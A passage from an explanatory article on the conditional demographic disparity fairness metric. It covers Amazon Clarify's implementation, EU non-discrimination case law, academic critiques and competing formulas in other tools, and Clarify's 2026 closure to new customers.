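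Krishnaram Kenthapadi, who led the scientific work on Clarify, said in Amazon Science's *How Clarify helps machine learning developers detect unintended bias* that social and legal considerations might need to guide which metrics to use and which attributes to test. Hardt and colleagues recommend involving lawyers, policy staff and affected communities. The manual's page on CDD links to the Oxford paper and describes the metric as useful for "exploring" concepts in EU and UK discrimination law. That description is suitably modest, but the page gives no guidance on which factors a court might accept.

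The developer also sets the thresholds when Clarify monitors a model in use, by choosing a range of acceptable values for a metric. Clarify compares this range with a 95% confidence interval for the metric's value in the latest data. It estimates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the metric for each one. If the interval and the acceptable range do not overlap, Clarify sends an alert. Using an interval guards against false alarms when there is little new data, and the system is close to the "early warning system" that Wachter and colleagues had in mind. But the company that runs the model decides what counts as a warning, and the alert is the kind of yes-or-no signal that Wachter and colleagues had hoped to avoid in court.

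### Early use

Hardt and colleagues report that 36% of the jobs customers ran in Clarify's first few months calculated bias metrics, while 64% calculated explanations of models. Bias monitoring accounted for 21% of all jobs and one-off bias evaluations for 15%.

These figures may understate customers' interest in bias analysis. AutoPilot, an Amazon tool that builds models automatically, began using Clarify in March 2021 and produced 54% of the explanation jobs. If both sets of figures cover the same period, about a third of all jobs were explanation jobs from AutoPilot, and bias analyses made up more than half of the rest.

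Hardt and colleagues do not give usage figures for individual metrics, so it is unknown how many customers calculated CDD or what they did with the result. The two customers they describe in detail both used Clarify to explain model predictions. Zopa, a lender, used it to show its staff why a model had flagged an application as possible fraud. The German football league used it to see which features of a shot made its model predict a goal.

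## Reception, later law and the closing of Clarify

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave a fuller legal argument for preferring CDD to other fairness metrics. The paper lists Russell's employer as Amazon Web Services.

### Metrics that preserve bias

The paper opens with the algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels. Because the algorithm relied on each school's past results, it capped the marks of strong pupils at schools that had done badly. Pupils from ethnic minorities lost out disproportionately. The algorithm still worked well by the usual standard of reproducing past patterns.

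Many fairness metrics share this weakness. Wachter and colleagues call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly copied the recorded outcomes would always pass it. One example is equalized odds, which requires a model to make errors at the same rates for each group. Suppose a firm hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women. A model that repeats those decisions makes no errors when measured against the firm's data, so it satisfies equalized odds. But its demographic disparity is 0.24, the difference between women's share of those rejected (57%) and their share of those hired (33%).

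Metrics that such a model could fail are called "bias transforming", and CDD is one of them. According to the paper's text, 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review are bias preserving, but its table lists only 11, plus two that qualify if perfect predictions are possible without using the protected characteristic.

The legal argument is that EU law aims to remove the effects of past inequality as well as to treat people alike. If a company uses a bias-preserving metric to guide decisions in a field with a known history of inequality, a claimant might establish prima facie discrimination by showing only that history. The company would then have to prove that its choice of metric was necessary, which is difficult when a less harmful one exists. This case is hypothetical, and it is doubtful that the history alone would be enough, because past inequality in an industry does not show that a particular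 company's model disadvantages anyone. The model's own decisions would be much better evidence.

The paper recommends bias-transforming metrics for making decisions about people. For testing, Wachter and colleagues accept both types and advise developers to use as wide a range as possible. Clarify is mainly a testing tool, so its long list of metrics fits this advice better than it fits the common standard they hoped for in the earlier paper.

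### When the factor is itself unequal

Equalized odds is mathematically a form of conditional parity that holds the recorded outcome fixed. CDD would therefore also preserve past bias if a developer stratified by past hiring decisions, so whether it exposes inequality depends on the factor used for the strata.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, whatever their sex, and receives 1,000 applications from each sex. If 70% of the men and 30% of the women are high earners, the lender accepts 620 men and 380 women. Demographic disparity is 0.24, but CDD with income held fixed is zero. If the women earn less because of discrimination, holding income fixed removes the inequality that a claimant would want a court to see.

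Wachter and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and warn that developers may choose factors that make their systems look better. But ignoring income could also do harm, since a lender that equalised acceptance rates might lend to people who could not repay and drive some into bankruptcy. Wachter and colleagues argue that companies should publish the chosen factor with the statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it, and that courts and legislators should ultimately decide which factors are acceptable.

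This is a reasonable division of labour, but it depends on companies publishing their reports. Clarify saves the reports to the customer's own storage, and a company that has picked a convenient factor has little reason to share them. A court can reject the factor only if a case reaches it.

Holding a factor fixed can also reveal discrimination. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves half of its male and half of its female applicants.

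| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

At every income level, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's. The overall rates match only because the women who applied earn more. Demographic disparity is zero, but Amazon's formula for CDD gives 0.133 if equal numbers of men and women applied.

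### Can a statistic express EU law?

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that no value of a fairness metric makes a system lawful, because the law has no explicit rule that a programmer could encode. Wachter and colleagues had already reached this conclusion, but Weerts and colleagues add that the Court of Justice seldom states the principle by which it accepts one disparity and rejects another.

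Their most telling example is *YS v NK*, in which an older man challenged a cut to certain large pensions that affected more men than women. Advocate General Kokott, advising the Court, thought that this would at most reflect the existing advantage of men, who earned more and held more management posts. Weerts and colleagues infer that the law is aimed at rules that reinforce inequality, rather than at every imbalance. An adviser's opinion is limited support for such a broad conclusion, but the case shows a limit of CDD. The formula gives equal weight to disparities of the same size against men and against women, while a judge may treat them differently.

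This criticism does not count strongly against CDD as evidence for a judge to weigh, which is how Wachter and colleagues meant it to be used. It would be decisive against a company that treated a CDD of zero as proof of compliance, because the company might have reached zero by, for example, rejecting more men. In *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, the Court held that an employer could not restore equality by taking a benefit away from the workers who had it, and had to extend it to the others.

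Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, object to an earlier study that paired each legal system with one statistic. They note that the EU directives point towards the difference between two groups' rates, while some of the Court's judgments point towards the ratio. Their objection applies equally to CDD and weakens the claim that it is the metric "most compatible" with the Court's approach. *Seymour-Smith* supports comparing both groups, but it does not specify a single formula.

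Claimants may also succeed without such a formula, since the Court does not require statistics, as Kirat and colleagues point out. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found prima facie discrimination in an interim judgment. According to Weerts and colleagues, the evidence was the student's own experience and research showing that face recognition works less well for some groups.

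### Training for one kind of fairness and testing for another

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested what happens to CDD when developers train a model to satisfy demographic parity, which means equal acceptance rates for each group. They used three American datasets:

- COMPAS covers 7,214 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether police will rearrest them within two years. The factor held fixed is the number of prior convictions.
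- Adult covers 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The factor is education.
- Law covers 124,557 people in the admissions data of public law schools, and the model predicts whether a school admitted them. The factor is their grade average, in three bands.

For each dataset, they trained models with increasingly strict limits on the difference between groups' acceptance rates, once for sex and once for race. They then picked the limit that seemed to best balance fairness and accuracy.

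They report both measures as ratios, where 1 means parity and 0 means complete inequality. For demographic parity, they divide the lower acceptance rate by the higher. For CDD, they take the protected group's shares of the accepted and refused people in each stratum, divide the smaller share by the larger, and average the results across strata.

| Dataset and characteristic | Parity: recorded outcomes | Parity: ordinary model | Parity: constrained model | CDD: recorded outcomes | CDD: ordinary model | CDD: constrained model |
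|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Adult, sex | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Law, sex | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Law, race | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The constraint improved demographic parity over the ordinary model in five of the six cases, but improved CDD in only three. In COMPAS, the acceptance rates of black and white defendants moved closer while CDD fell from 0.71 to 0.57. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would have missed the drop in CDD, which is a good reason to calculate both.

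Little more can be concluded from the numbers. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the factors and limits arbitrarily because they had no legal or subject experts to consult. On the Adult data, the constrained models were 60–70% accurate, while predicting a low income for everyone would have been 76% accurate.

They also wrongly treat the gap between the two ratios as the part of the inequality that the chosen factor explains, because the ratios differ even when there is no factor. If a firm accepts 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.75, but women are 43% of those accepted and 67% of those refused, a ratio of 0.64. On the Adult data, CDD was also much worse than demographic parity for the ordinary model, so their conclusion that education explained the difference makes little sense.

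They also suggest that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, should set a permitted range for such metrics. A company whose metrics fell outside the range would be presumed to discriminate, while a claimant would have to prove discrimination if they fell inside it. This would give developers the certainty that Weerts and colleagues say is missing, but legislators would have to decide how much inequality to allow and which factors can explain it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues note that grades, for example, may reflect historical inequality.

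### Different measures with the same name

CDD as Wachter and colleagues defined it works only for yes-or-no decisions. A bank also decides how much to lend and at what interest rate. Ghassemi and colleagues, most of them at J.P. Morgan, developed versions of CDD for these decisions and presented them at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2025.

They compare the full range of outcomes for two groups in each stratum using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one group's distribution of outcomes into the other's. If a bank offers every man a loan of $10,000, but offers half the women $5,000 and the other half $15,000, the average loan is the same for both groups. Each woman's loan would still have to change by $5,000 to match the men's, so the distance is $5,000.

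For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest form of the distance is the absolute difference in acceptance rates. Unlike the earlier formula, it does not shrink when the protected group is small, so an employer who refused to hire men with beards would score 0.635 for its treatment of Sikhs instead of 0.022. Disparities in opposite directions also no longer cancel out, because a distance is never negative. However, it no longer shows which group did worse.

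The distances from each stratum still have to be combined. Ghassemi and colleagues write that they know of no earlier research on how to do this, although both the Oxford paper and Clarify had used an average weighted by stratum size. They consider weighting every stratum equally, weighting each by its number of people, or giving each protected group equal influence on the weights. The last option matters if, for example, 95% of a firm's applicants are men and most of them apply for engineering jobs. If strata were weighted by number of people, engineering would dominate the result even if most women applied elsewhere.

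Another of their versions treats the comparison as one transport problem, with an infinite cost for moving anyone between strata. Taken literally, this version gives an infinite disparity whenever the two groups are spread differently across the strata, as they are in the paper's loan example. The training method uses a large finite cost instead.

Ghassemi and colleagues then used these measures as a penalty when training small neural networks, and tested the results on four datasets. Their methods generally gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the alternatives, though each did best on the measure it had been trained to reduce. A model that used only the permitted factor had no conditional disparity, but its predictions were poor. The methods can handle factors with many values, but they need several people at each value, and the user still chooses the factor.

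IBM's AIF360 has a function called "conditional demographic disparity" that, as documented, does not hold any factor fixed. The user supplies the outcomes and the protected characteristic but has no separate input for a factor such as department. The documented formula subtracts each protected group's share of all acceptances from its share of all refusals, then averages the differences, weighted by group size.

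With two groups, the two differences are always equal and opposite, so the average mostly reflects which group is larger. If an employer accepted all 1,000 men who applied and rejected all 1,000 women, the average would be zero. Grouping the Berkeley admissions figures by sex gives −0.025, which is misleadingly close to the correct CDD of −0.020 even though the calculation does not use the departments.

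The loan example shows how much the definitions now differ. The table covers a hypothetical 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, with income held fixed in every row except the last.

| Version | Result | Value that means parity |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | 0.133 | 0 |
| Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues | 0.66 | 1 |
| Ghassemi and colleagues, simplest version | 0.20 | 0 |
| AIF360, documented formula grouped by sex | 0 | 0 |

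A CDD value reported without its formula is therefore almost useless as evidence. Under the last version, a lender would pass even if it approved women less often than men at every income level.

### The closing of Clarify

Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can keep using the service, and the company will maintain its security and availability but plans no new features. AWS gives no reason in the notice beyond "careful consideration", so the closure is not evidence for or against any of the metrics.

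AWS advises developers who want a replacement to calculate the bias metrics themselves with pandas and scikit-learn, two free programming libraries. It describes the metrics as "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency". It names four of them, including the acceptance-rate gaps DPL and DPPL, but does not mention CDD.

The description suits the acceptance-rate gap, which takes one subtraction, better than it suits CDD. A developer who calculates CDD must choose a factor, decide how to combine the strata and deal with any stratum in which everyone has the same outcome. The formula is not standardized either, as IBM's version shows.

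AWS also tells developers to take the exact formulas from Clarify's manual so that their results match Clarify's. This advice fails for CDD because the manual's formula is wrong. Amazon's open-source code is a better guide, as long as developers correct how it handles strata in which everyone is accepted or everyone is refused.

New customers are now less likely to come across CDD, since they will no longer see it in a list of metrics and must already know to look for it. Those who write their own version need only a few lines of code, and they can report the protected group's share of accepted and refused people in each stratum, as Wachter and colleagues originally proposed, instead of Clarify's single average.
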